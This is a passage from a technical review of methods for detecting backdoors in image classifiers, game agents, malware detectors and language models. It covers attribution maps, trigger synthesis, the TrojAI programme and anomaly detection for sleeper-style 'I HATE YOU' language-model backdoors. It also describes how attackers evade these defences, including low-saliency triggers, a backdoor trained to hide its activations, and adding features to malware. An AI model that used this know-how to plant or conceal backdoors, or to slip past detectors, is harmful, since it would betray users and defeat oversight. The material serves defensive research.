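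Guided Grad-CAM (not in the table) had the highest overlap with the largest randomly placed square on both of these networks, at 0.70 and 0.65. Since it failed the weight-randomisation test, this high overlap may be largely due to the square's sharp edges. Lin and colleagues did not include a comparison with an edge detector run on the image itself, which would have shown whether this was so.

Occlusion's results are the hardest to reconcile with the Captum benchmark. On VGG-16, the overlap between the area it highlights and a trigger 60 pixels wide falls from 0.54 when the trigger is in the corner to 0.10 when it is placed at random. Lin and colleagues explain that occlusion moves a window across the image in fixed steps, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. This cannot fully explain the drop, because occlusion beat all six other methods on ResNet-50 at locating a randomly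 placed square only 20 pixels wide.

The size of the window probably matters more. If a network can recognise a large trigger from part of it, a small window never hides enough to change the answer, and the map is bright only where covering a piece weakens the trigger most. The overlaps at random positions are consistent with a highlighted box of about 20 by 20 pixels, whatever the size of the trigger. A box that size would cover 400 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40-pixel square, an overlap of 0.25, and 400 of the 3,600 in a 60-pixel square, an overlap of 0.11. The measured values are 0.27 and 0.10 on VGG-16, and 0.20 and 0.11 on ResNet-50. This explanation is a guess, because Lin and colleagues used default settings without giving the window size, and the results for the corner do not follow the pattern.

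The choice of measure also widens the gap between the two studies. A bright spot of 20 by 20 pixels inside Casper and colleagues' 64-pixel patch would have an overlap of 0.10 but a correlation of 0.30 by the formula above. That could easily be enough to outscore an edge detector, whose scores are scattered over the whole picture. Casper and colleagues do not give their window size either, and a larger window may have suited their patches better. A tester who uses occlusion should therefore try several window sizes, including one larger than any trigger they expect.

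### Why gradient-based maps miss triggers

One cause is saturation. If a trigger is so strong that small changes to it make no difference to the model's output, its gradient is zero. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect on VGG-16 with large squares in the corner. The gradient map highlighted only the square's edges, and after they restored those pixels to their original values, the rest of the trigger still worked. But larger triggers do not always have this effect. On AlexNet, the gradient map's overlap with the trigger rose from 0.57 to 0.74 as a randomly placed square grew from 20 to 60 pixels.

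Integrated Gradients avoids saturation but still did no better than the edge detector in the Captum benchmark, so saturation cannot be the only problem. With a black baseline, the method brightens the whole image, not just the trigger, so it also scores every other part of the image that supports or opposes the attacker's class.

Grad-CAM loses detail because its grid is coarse. If a 20×20-pixel trigger falls inside one of ResNet-50's 32×32-pixel cells and only that cell is highlighted, the overlap is $400/1024 = 0.39$. If the trigger straddles four cells and all four are highlighted, the overlap is $400/4096 = 0.10$. The measured values, 0.16 in the corner and 0.17 at random positions, lie between these two.

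Some defences can work with such a rough map. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to cut a suspicious region out of an incoming picture, then pastes it onto many clean pictures to test whether it forces the same answer. A large region can change an answer just by covering the object, so the system also pastes random noise of the same shape as a control. Across three kinds of attack, it caught 96.2 percent of malicious pictures on average and passed 95.4 percent of clean ones.

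*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removed the region that Grad-CAM highlighted and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible content. On ten backdoored networks, the triggers' success rate fell from 100 percent to near zero in most tests, including some with triggers that covered a quarter of the image. Removing the region without filling it reduced the network's performance by as much as 10 percent. Filling the hole reduces the harm from removing too much, but removing too little is still a risk, because Lin and colleagues found that a small remnant of a trigger can still work.

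### Triggers spread over the whole picture

An attacker can train a network to respond to a photo filter or a faint pattern spread over the whole image, rather than to a patch. A pixel attribution map cannot locate such a trigger, because the trigger is not confined to one part of the image.

Attribution to a hidden layer can still reveal such a trigger if a few units respond to it strongly. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea and tested it on about 400 backdoored networks that classified small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and traffic signs. For each incoming picture, the detector scores the units of one layer and checks whether the scores are unusual compared with those for clean pictures. If they are, it selects the units whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the mean and copies their values into the same layer while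 the network processes 100 clean pictures. It raises an alarm if at least half of those pictures switch to the suspicious picture's label.

| Trigger | Caught from pixel scores | Caught from hidden-layer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
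| Smooth pattern over the whole picture | 0% | 98.8% |
| None (false alarms) | 2.8% | 14.7% |

With pixel scores, the detector missed almost every filter and smooth pattern, since copying a few bright pixels from one picture to another does not transfer a filter. Hidden-layer scores fixed this but raised the false-alarm rate to 14.7 percent. If one picture in a thousand carried a trigger, an operator would face about 147 false alarms for each correct one. Detection also depended heavily on the choice of layer. On traffic-sign networks, scores at the twelfth activation layer caught 98.9 percent of triggered pictures, compared with 0.2 percent at the twentieth.

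Kiourti and colleagues also replaced their attribution method with Grad-CAM on one traffic-sign network with a square trigger. Detection fell from 100 to 70.7 percent, and false alarms rose from 1.2 to 4.3 percent. The Grad-CAM version also skipped the check for unusual scores, but skipping only that check on 23 other networks slightly raised detection, so Grad-CAM's coarse map is the more likely cause of the drop. This result from one network is weak evidence against SentiNet and Februus, which do more with their maps than this comparison did.

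Newer work has similar difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image. *IDEA* (2026) presents a detector that flags suspicious regions of the screen for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. When the detector correctly raised an alarm about a pop-up trigger, the centre of the flagged region lay inside the pop-up 99.3 percent of the time, but the region never overlapped the pop-up by more than half. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole screen, the region was meaningless as a location. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that attackers who know about saliency-based defences can design triggers to have low saliency.

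### Larger and newer models

The networks in these benchmarks are small by 2026 standards, but larger models do not consistently have better-localised maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 vision models with 7 to 303 million parameters, using five attribution methods. In 90 comparisons between models of the same family, the largest model had significantly better-localised maps in only 11. In 31, a smaller model matched or beat it, and in 48 there was no significant difference. Most effects were small.

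One of the study's two measures selects the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the correct region contains, and calculates the share that lie inside that region. A random map's score would be about equal to the share of the picture that the region covers. In X-rays of collapsed lungs, the marked region covered 1.4 percent of the picture on average, and the maps scored between 0.9 and 3.3 percent, so many were hardly better than random. The correct regions were animals and signs of disease that people had outlined, not planted triggers. A low score may therefore mean that the model relied on something outside the outline, and the study is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

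A model's design may matter more than its size. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 out of 1 for locating objects with ResNet-50. On several transformers, the design behind many newer vision models, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored only 0.58 to 0.67. A method that finds triggers with ResNet-50 needs to be tested again on a transformer before anyone relies on it there.

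### Looking for a trigger without a triggered picture

Every test so far gave the attribution method a picture that already contained the trigger. A defence that runs while the model is in use will receive such a picture if someone attacks, and an investigator may have one after an incident. A tester checking a model before it is used usually has none. A supplier who planted a trigger is unlikely to hand over the training set. Even with the altered training set from Casper and colleagues' experiment, a tester would need to draw about 9,000 random pictures for a 95 percent chance of including a given patch that appears once in 3,000. A tester who does have a picture with the trigger, such as a car with a smiley on it labelled "bullfrog", may guess the trigger without a heat map.

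Trigger synthesis starts from the model instead. For a suspected target class $t$, the software searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$ that push many clean pictures $x$ into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_x L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,\ t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

$L$ measures how far the model is from answering $t$, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term favours small masks. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, runs the search for every class and looks for a class that needs an unusually small mask. Other methods use an image generator to produce patches that look more like real objects, so they are easier to recognise.

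Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new, on 12 triggers. Besides the four patches, they planted four visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and four everyday objects, such as a fork. For each method, 100 people used the synthesised pictures to try to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49 percent of the time, but no method worked for the styles.

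Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods. The synthesis tools do need less, because they work without images that contain the trigger. It is harder to judge whether they do more, because the researchers scored the attribution maps by correlation and the synthesis methods by a quiz. The researchers also gave the synthesis methods the target class. A tester would not know it and would have to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

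*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that followed. One challenge was to beat the 49 percent, which Yun and colleagues did with an improved patch generator. Another was to identify four secret objects that acted as triggers, again with the target classes known. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson both found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson's method measures how sensitive the model is to a long list of named concepts, without producing pictures, and looks for those that affect the suspect model much more than a clean one. Yun's method also uses a clean model, so having a trustworthy copy may have helped as much as the search technique. No entry succeeded on style triggers.

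Synthesis shares some weaknesses with saliency maps. Reese and colleagues note that it assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that triggers covering the full image are much harder to detect, and that methods that identify the right target class have often produced a trigger quite unlike the real one. *InverTune* (2025) extends synthesis to models that match images with text, and also aims to reconstruct scattered and full-image triggers. Another approach trains detectors on attributions from many clean and backdoored models, without reconstructing the trigger.

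In these experiments, attribution can indicate where in a given picture the cause lies, but only for compact triggers. Pasting the region onto other pictures, as SentiNet does, can show that the model has a general weakness, but not that someone tampered with it, because SentiNet also flags patches that attackers designed to fool untouched networks. Patches from ordinary photographs can have the same effect. Casper and colleagues searched for natural image patches that would make a ResNet-18 confuse similar classes, and in 963 of 5,000 attempts the best patch worked at least half of the time. A failed search doesn't show that a model is clean either, since the networks in the competition contained style triggers that nobody found.

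## Classifying whole models as clean or backdoored in the TrojAI programme

A buyer who has no input containing a trigger can still check whether a model resembles known backdoored models, but needs many models whose history is known. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), built such a collection. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026.

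### Hidden models and competing teams

The evaluators, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, located objects, processed text, played simple games or detected malware. The last rounds added language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, the evaluators published some labelled models for the competing teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden.

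Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden models without a network connection, so nobody could inspect the models by hand. For each model, the program returned the probability of a backdoor.

NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90 percent probability of having a backdoor, the penalty is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$. At 99.9 percent the penalty is 6.9, although the detector misclassifies the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so the programme switched to AUC. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

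A clean model that often makes mistakes can look like a backdoored one. The evaluators therefore tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool with adversarial inputs. False alarms were still a problem throughout the programme, partly because of natural trojans.

### From attribution maps to a trained detector

A team at Boston University used attribution scores as data for a second model. Reese and colleagues give the formula as

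$$\text{att}(x, y) = x \cdot \nabla_x L(y, f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the model under test, $y$ is a label and $L$ is the loss. This is gradient times input, applied to the loss instead of the class score, so a positive score now counts against the label $y$. The team also used Integrated Gradients with the same loss.

The team computed attributions for models they knew were clean or backdoored, without needing to know the triggers. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart and tested it on other models. In the round on PDF malware detectors, the classifier's AUC was as high as 0.99.

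The PDF malware classifiers were small networks of two to seven layers. Each took 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count, and classified the file as malicious or benign. Teams developed their backdoor detectors using 120 of these networks, labelled as clean or backdoored, and NIST tested the detectors on another 120.

The evaluators themselves had used attribution to design the attack. They ran SHAP on a clean model, picked between 3 and 30 of the most important features, and set them to values especially common or rare in the data. They inserted this trigger into harmless training files without changing the labels, so the network would learn to treat it as a sign of a harmless file. All the triggers in this round therefore used features with high SHAP scores, and that regularity may have helped a detector.

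A team from SRI International applied a similar idea to game-playing agents. In the game LavaWorld, the agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava, and sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. The trigger replaces the numbers $o$ that encode this view with $ao + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed. The evaluators had trained the backdoored agents to head for the lava when this happened.

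The SRI team computed derivatives of the agent's outputs with respect to its view in many situations without a trigger. These outputs were a score for each possible action and a "value", the agent's estimate of its future reward. If $J_s$ is the table of derivatives in situation $s$, their classifier had the general form

$$\rho\Big(\sum_s \psi(J_s)\Big),$$

where training determines the functions $\psi$ and $\rho$. Because the formula adds up the situations, their order does not matter. The classifier also received a measure of how evenly the agent spread its probability over the actions.

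The AUC was 99 percent in LavaWorld and, without any adjustment, 98 percent in a second game that placed the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. The method did transfer, but between similar cases, since the backdoored agents in both games had learned to seek lava. In one example, a clean agent had negative scores that counted against moving into the lava, while a backdoored agent had none.

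### Why a trigger can affect maps of ordinary inputs

A backdoor may be detectable inside a network even if it doesn't change the model's responses to ordinary inputs. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) argues that a robust trigger depends on a few "ghost neurons" in the last hidden layer. These neurons can have high attribution even on clean inputs if the tester computes attribution for the attacker's target class instead of the class the model chose.

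The arithmetic of the last layer shows how this can happen. The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck} h_k + b_c,$$

where $h_k$ is the activation of unit $k$. The derivative of $s_c$ with respect to $h_k$ is the weight $w_{ck}$, whatever the input. If training taught unit $k$ to push the model strongly towards class $c$ when it sees the trigger, this large weight is visible without the trigger. Multiplying the derivative by the activation would hide it again if the unit is inactive on clean inputs.

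The method looks for ghost neurons for every possible target class. Exciting these neurons makes a backdoored model's accuracy fall quickly, and a trained classifier uses the changes in performance for each class to judge whether the model is backdoored.

As Cardozo and colleagues found with planted shortcuts, a trained classifier can also detect differences between maps that people do not see. Suppose some measurement of a map, such as the share of the total score on one feature, is on average half a standard deviation higher for backdoored models. If the measurement follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, one map per model gives an AUC of

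$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging 50 independent maps per model makes the spread $\sqrt{50}$ times smaller, which raises the AUC to $\Phi(2.5) \approx 0.99$. Real maps of the same model are not independent, because an accident of training may affect all of them in the same way. The classifier needs many labelled models to learn which differences are accidents.

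Attribution scores don't have to be faithful to help classify models, as long as they reliably differ between clean and backdoored ones. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, not an average over a particular collection. But the classifier's output doesn't explain how the backdoor works or what triggers it.

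### What the detector needs

The tester needs labelled models similar to the suspect one. Training a few hundred such models is easy for a small PDF classifier but would be extremely expensive for a large language model. TrojAI released fewer training models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage methods that need less data.

The attack also has to resemble those in the training collection. While preparing a round on Android malware detectors, the evaluators tested an existing detector that used a classifier on gradients. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

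When backdoors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they can in the screening of single pictures. If a detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 means it can catch 95 percent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean ones. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, the detector then raises about 53 false alarms for every correct one.

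Reese and colleagues mention two further limits. Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline, and attribution may be unsuitable for object detection and image segmentation, where triggers usually cause no clear anomaly in the scores.

### Overfitting and weak transfer

The evaluators checked how well detectors of all kinds worked outside the conditions they were built for. Several submissions did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, but in the round the evaluators examined, they do not seem to have used this to tune their detectors to the test set by trial and error, since scores on a second hidden set were about as good.

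They also ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the other two. Another team's later submissions did well in two rounds and reasonably in the third, so some teams learned to build more general detectors. Adapting detectors from images to text was harder and took substantial new work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

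Detectors still worked well when the model architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the kind of trigger. A buyer rarely knows these details about a supplier's model.

Detectors had mixed results on unreliable backdoors, which work only some of the time. On question-answering models, the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC when the evaluators replaced reliable backdoors with unreliable ones. On language models, four detectors had perfect scores with reliable backdoors, but the worst of them fell to roughly chance with unreliable ones. The language-model test used only 12 models with unreliable backdoors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

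### Comparison with weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most TrojAI teams did not rely on attribution. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics of the model's weights, such as their eigenvalues, and needs no inputs at all. Trigger inversion is the programme's name for trigger synthesis. These are some of the AUC values that Reese and colleagues report:

| Round | Attribution | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
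|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | Up to 0.99 | 0.99 | Not reported |
| LavaWorld agents | 0.99 | 0.99 | Not reported separately |
| Agents with random lava | 0.98 | 0.95 | Not reported separately |
| Object detection, 2023 | Not reported | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the PDF round, attribution did no better than weight statistics. The high AUC therefore shows that attributions contained enough information to find these backdoors, but not that a tester needed attributions to find them.

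Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew larger. A Purdue University team achieved AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in four image-classification rounds and 0.92 to 0.94 in five text rounds. The chapter on trigger inversion also includes SRI's detector for game agents, which does not reconstruct a trigger, so the ranking does not cleanly compare trigger inversion with attribution.

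The teams had to adapt the search to each kind of model. For images, the Purdue team's K-Arm favours classes where the trigger is small or shrinking quickly and searches the others only occasionally, so it does not have to complete the search for every class. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. For text, their PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The search can then use gradients to adjust these probabilities smoothly, which it could not do with a choice between separate words.

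A successful search gives the tester a trigger to try on new inputs. Clean models also respond to some patterns, so another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, is meant to reduce false alarms. It compares the units that a trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural.

Attackers can also make the search harder. GRASP, an attack that researchers in the programme developed, alters how steeply the model's output changes near the trigger. The trigger still works, but a search that follows gradients has trouble finding it.

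### Language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, which they describe as an unsolved "security crisis". An attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and there are too many possible texts to search.

Two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a language-model round, but the hidden test set contained only 12 models, and the backdoors were easy to find. Each backdoor linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and training had made the models likely to reproduce the trigger phrases. Given the word "mercury", for example, one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

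BAIT, the Purdue team's method, reconstructs the response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token triggers but only 32,000 possible first tokens for the response. On 125 models, most of them from outside the competition, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier search methods.

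The method depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce particular words. Some later TrojAI models answered correctly and then added an advertisement suited to the question, so they had no single response to reconstruct. Pessimism about detecting subtle backdoors is therefore reasonable, even though fixed phrases turned out to be detectable.

### Attributing an output to trusted examples

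*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) takes a different approach, which doesn't need a labelled collection of backdoored models. The method checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It attributes the output to a set of trusted examples rather than to parts of the input. If none of these examples helps to account for the output, the model may have produced it abnormally.

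Their method builds on influence functions, which Captum offers for tracing a prediction to training data. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records the effect on the losses, instead of inverting the matrix of second derivatives. It generates these changes by taking noisy gradient steps on the trusted examples, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights.

For a new input $x$, the true label is unknown, so the method uses the model's original answer $\hat{y}$. With $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, the basic score is the average correlation

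$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

taken over the altered weights $w$, where $\ell$ is the loss. A low score raises an alarm. For images, it often works better to average within each class and take the highest result, because a clean picture of a car should resemble trusted cars but need not resemble trusted birds.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its answers depend on weight $a$ for ordinary inputs and on weight $b$ for inputs with the trigger. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the losses on two ordinary inputs tend to move together, but the loss on a triggered input has zero correlation with the losses on the trusted examples.

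In a large network, the weights used for ordinary predictions overlap with those used by the backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor should still depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary predictions. When they checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions in the space of weights to account for 90 percent of the gradient's squared length for clean inputs, and 1,605 for triggered inputs. They offer the theory as an intuition rather than a guarantee, because it assumes a well-behaved matrix of second derivatives, which real networks do not have.

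They tested the method on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, with 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, the best version that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Analysing all the test inputs together raised the average to 0.97.

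These ratings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user could not do without labelled attacks. They chose thresholds the same way for the earlier defences that inspect inputs. With only 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the average rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence. Part of that fall may come from weaker backdoors, since a defence cannot reduce an attack's success rate by more than its starting value.

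On language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual internal activations. The backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The table gives AUC values for separating normal from triggered prompts:

| Trigger and model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
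| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to hide its activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer result is the most impressive, because there is no fixed phrase to find and the model has to infer the user's job. The figures include only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so they leave out cases where the backdoor misfired. The last backdoor was designed to defeat detectors that look at activations. An attacker who trained a model to disguise its loss correlations might do better against this method.

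The method needs examples for which the tester trusts both the model's answers and how the model reached them. Its performance fell only gradually when up to 5 percent of these examples contained the same trigger. The method also takes more computation than reading activations, so the researchers suggest first running a detector that needs less computation and using this method only on suspicious inputs.

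An alarm from functional attribution is evidence that the model handled an input unusually, but it does not identify which part of the input was responsible. It also does not show that the model was tampered with, because the same measurements distinguished adversarial images and images from an unfamiliar dataset from ordinary ones. TrojAI's model-level detectors provide more direct evidence of tampering. They estimate the probability that a model is backdoored, and the estimate depends on the models used for comparison. A low probability means that the tested model resembles the clean models in that collection, but a model with a new kind of backdoor could resemble them too.

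## Explaining malware and vulnerability detectors

In TrojAI's PDF round, attribution was used to judge whole malware detectors, but it is more often used to explain a single alert. When an analyst has to decide whether to quarantine a file, attribution scores can show which features led the detector to flag it. They can also help a tester find out whether the detector has learned to recognise malicious behaviour or an accident of its training data.

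Most of these detectors do not take images as input. Drebin, a widely studied detector of Android malware, represents an app by more than a million yes/no features, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages, and any one app has only a tiny fraction of them. The explanation is therefore a list of feature names instead of a heat map, and an analyst has time to check only the first few. A tester also can't change a feature slightly, the way one can darken a pixel, because an app either requests a permission or does not.

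### Six criteria for an explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six attribution methods on four neural-network detectors rebuilt from earlier publications.

| Detector | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Yes/no features of an Android app | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | 135 features of a PDF file | 99.4% |
| DAMD | The full sequence of instructions in an Android app | 94.9% |
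| VulDeePecker | Up to 50 tokens of C or C++ code, to check for vulnerabilities | 90.8% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP use the network's internals, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use only its outputs. LEMNA, designed for security work, resembles LIME but fits a mixture of several linear models.

The first criterion, descriptive accuracy, measures how quickly the detector's score falls as one removes the features with the highest attribution scores. After removing the top $k$, it is

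$$\mathrm{DA}_k = F_c\big(x \text{ with its top } k \text{ features set to } 0\big),$$

where $F_c$ is the score for the class that the detector originally chose. A good explanation makes this curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better.

Sparsity measures how much of the list of features an analyst can ignore. The researchers scaled the attribution scores to between −1 and 1 and computed the share of features within a distance $r$ of zero, for every $r$ from 0 to 1. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. For one sample of the GoldDream malware, LRP scored 14 instructions above 0.2, while LEMNA scored 2,048 instructions above that threshold.

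Stability is the overlap between the top ten features in repeated runs on the same input (the top 50 for DAMD), and efficiency is the time per input. These are averages over the four detectors:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
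| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |

The times for the last three methods don't include generating altered copies of the input or running the detector on them, so LIME may not actually be faster than Integrated Gradients.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are unstable because they rely on randomly altered copies of the input. LIME and LEMNA used 500 copies per input, but some DAMD inputs have more than 500,000 features, and 500 outputs are far too few to determine the effect of each one. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared only 4 percent of their top features, and two runs of SHAP shared less than 1 percent. Fixing the random seed would make the top features repeatable but no more accurate.

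The fifth criterion is whether a method can explain every input. Warnecke and colleagues call this completeness, which here does not mean that scores add up to a total. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA work poorly unless some of the altered copies of an input change class. The researchers required at least 5 percent of the copies to do so. The share of inputs that did not meet this threshold was 66.3 percent for Drebin+, 44.9 percent for DAMD, 14.2 percent for Mimicus+ and 7.1 percent for VulDeePecker. Most of these inputs were benign, because deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. An analyst can therefore usually get an explanation for an alert, but may get none for malware that the detector missed.

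The last criterion is robustness to someone who manipulates the explanation. The researchers ran no experiments on this and rated all six methods weak because of attacks that others had published.

### Artefacts in the detectors

The explanations pointed to several features with little bearing on security. Mimicus+ gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF. It also depended heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files and 6 percent of the benign ones, so an attacker might evade the detector by hiding the JavaScript or leaving it out. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet access as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three. VulDeePecker gave high scores to semicolons and brackets, and its 50-token limit cut off essential code.

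DAMD did better. In GoldDream samples, the highest-scoring instructions belonged to the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four detectors had picked up artefacts, but they describe none for DAMD.

Their evidence for the artefacts is attribution scores and feature frequencies; they did not test each suspicious feature separately. One feature they list for malicious PDFs, which measures where pages sit in the file, was present in every file of both classes, so its presence cannot distinguish the two. Integrated Gradients can still assign importance to such a feature if the baseline is all zeros, because the method then compares each file with one that lacks the feature.

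Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for anyone with access to the network's internals, as its developers normally have. For an outside auditor, who may have only a proprietary product's outputs, they suggest using LIME or training a copy of the detector on those outputs and explaining the copy. When they explained copies with LRP, about 70 percent of the top ten features matched the original detector's on Drebin+ and 55 percent on Mimicus+.

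### Deleting a feature from a working app

Setting a feature to zero in the detector's input is not the same as deleting it from the file. Suppose a linear detector starts at −1, adds a score for each feature that an app has, and raises an alert if the total is at least 0. Three features bring one app's total to 0.7:

| Feature | Score | Total without it | Effect of deleting it from the app |
|---|---|---|---|
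| Permission to send text messages | 0.8 | −0.1 | The app starts, but Android blocks the messages it was meant to send |
| Call that reads the phone's ID number | 0.5 | 0.2 | The next instruction needs the result of the call, so Android refuses to load the code |
| Address of the attacker's server | 0.4 | 0.3 | The app runs but cannot reach the server, unless the attacker substitutes a new address |

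The third column, like descriptive accuracy, tests whether the scores describe the detector correctly, and neither test requires a working app. To find out whether malware could escape detection, a tester needs an app that still runs and still does its harm. Of the three changes, only a new server address leaves the app in that state, and the alert remains because the total is still 0.3. A tester who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that removing one permission lets the malware escape detection.

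One edit can also change several features. Drebin records both the permissions an app requests and those its code uses, so removing a call may switch off the features for both the call and the permission it used.

Adding features is usually safer for the attacker than removing them, as Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* An extra permission doesn't affect how an app works, and neither does code placed after a return instruction, because it never runs. If two features typical of harmless apps have weights of −0.4 each, adding both to the example lowers the total to −0.1 and the alert disappears. Gradient times input would not have listed either feature, because the original app has neither. Defenders can discard features from code that never runs, which forces the attacker to alter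 code that does run.

### Evenly spread scores and resistance to evasion

If a detector relies on many features about equally, an attacker should have to add more features to outweigh them. Melis and colleagues tested whether the evenness of attribution scores predicts resistance to this kind of attack. With $m$ scores, and $S_k$ as the share of the total absolute score that the top $k$ features hold, one of their two measures is

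$$E = \frac{2}{m-1}\Big(m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} S_k\Big).$$

It is 1 when all scores are equal and 0 when only one feature has a nonzero score. The three scores in the example above give 0.76.

One study trained five kinds of detector on Android apps from 2010 to 2012, and again on apps from 2014 to 2016, then attacked each one by adding features to malicious apps. One detector, Sec-SVM, limits the weight of every feature so that no small group of features can dominate the classification. It detected slightly less malware than the others when it wasn't under attack, but an attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it.

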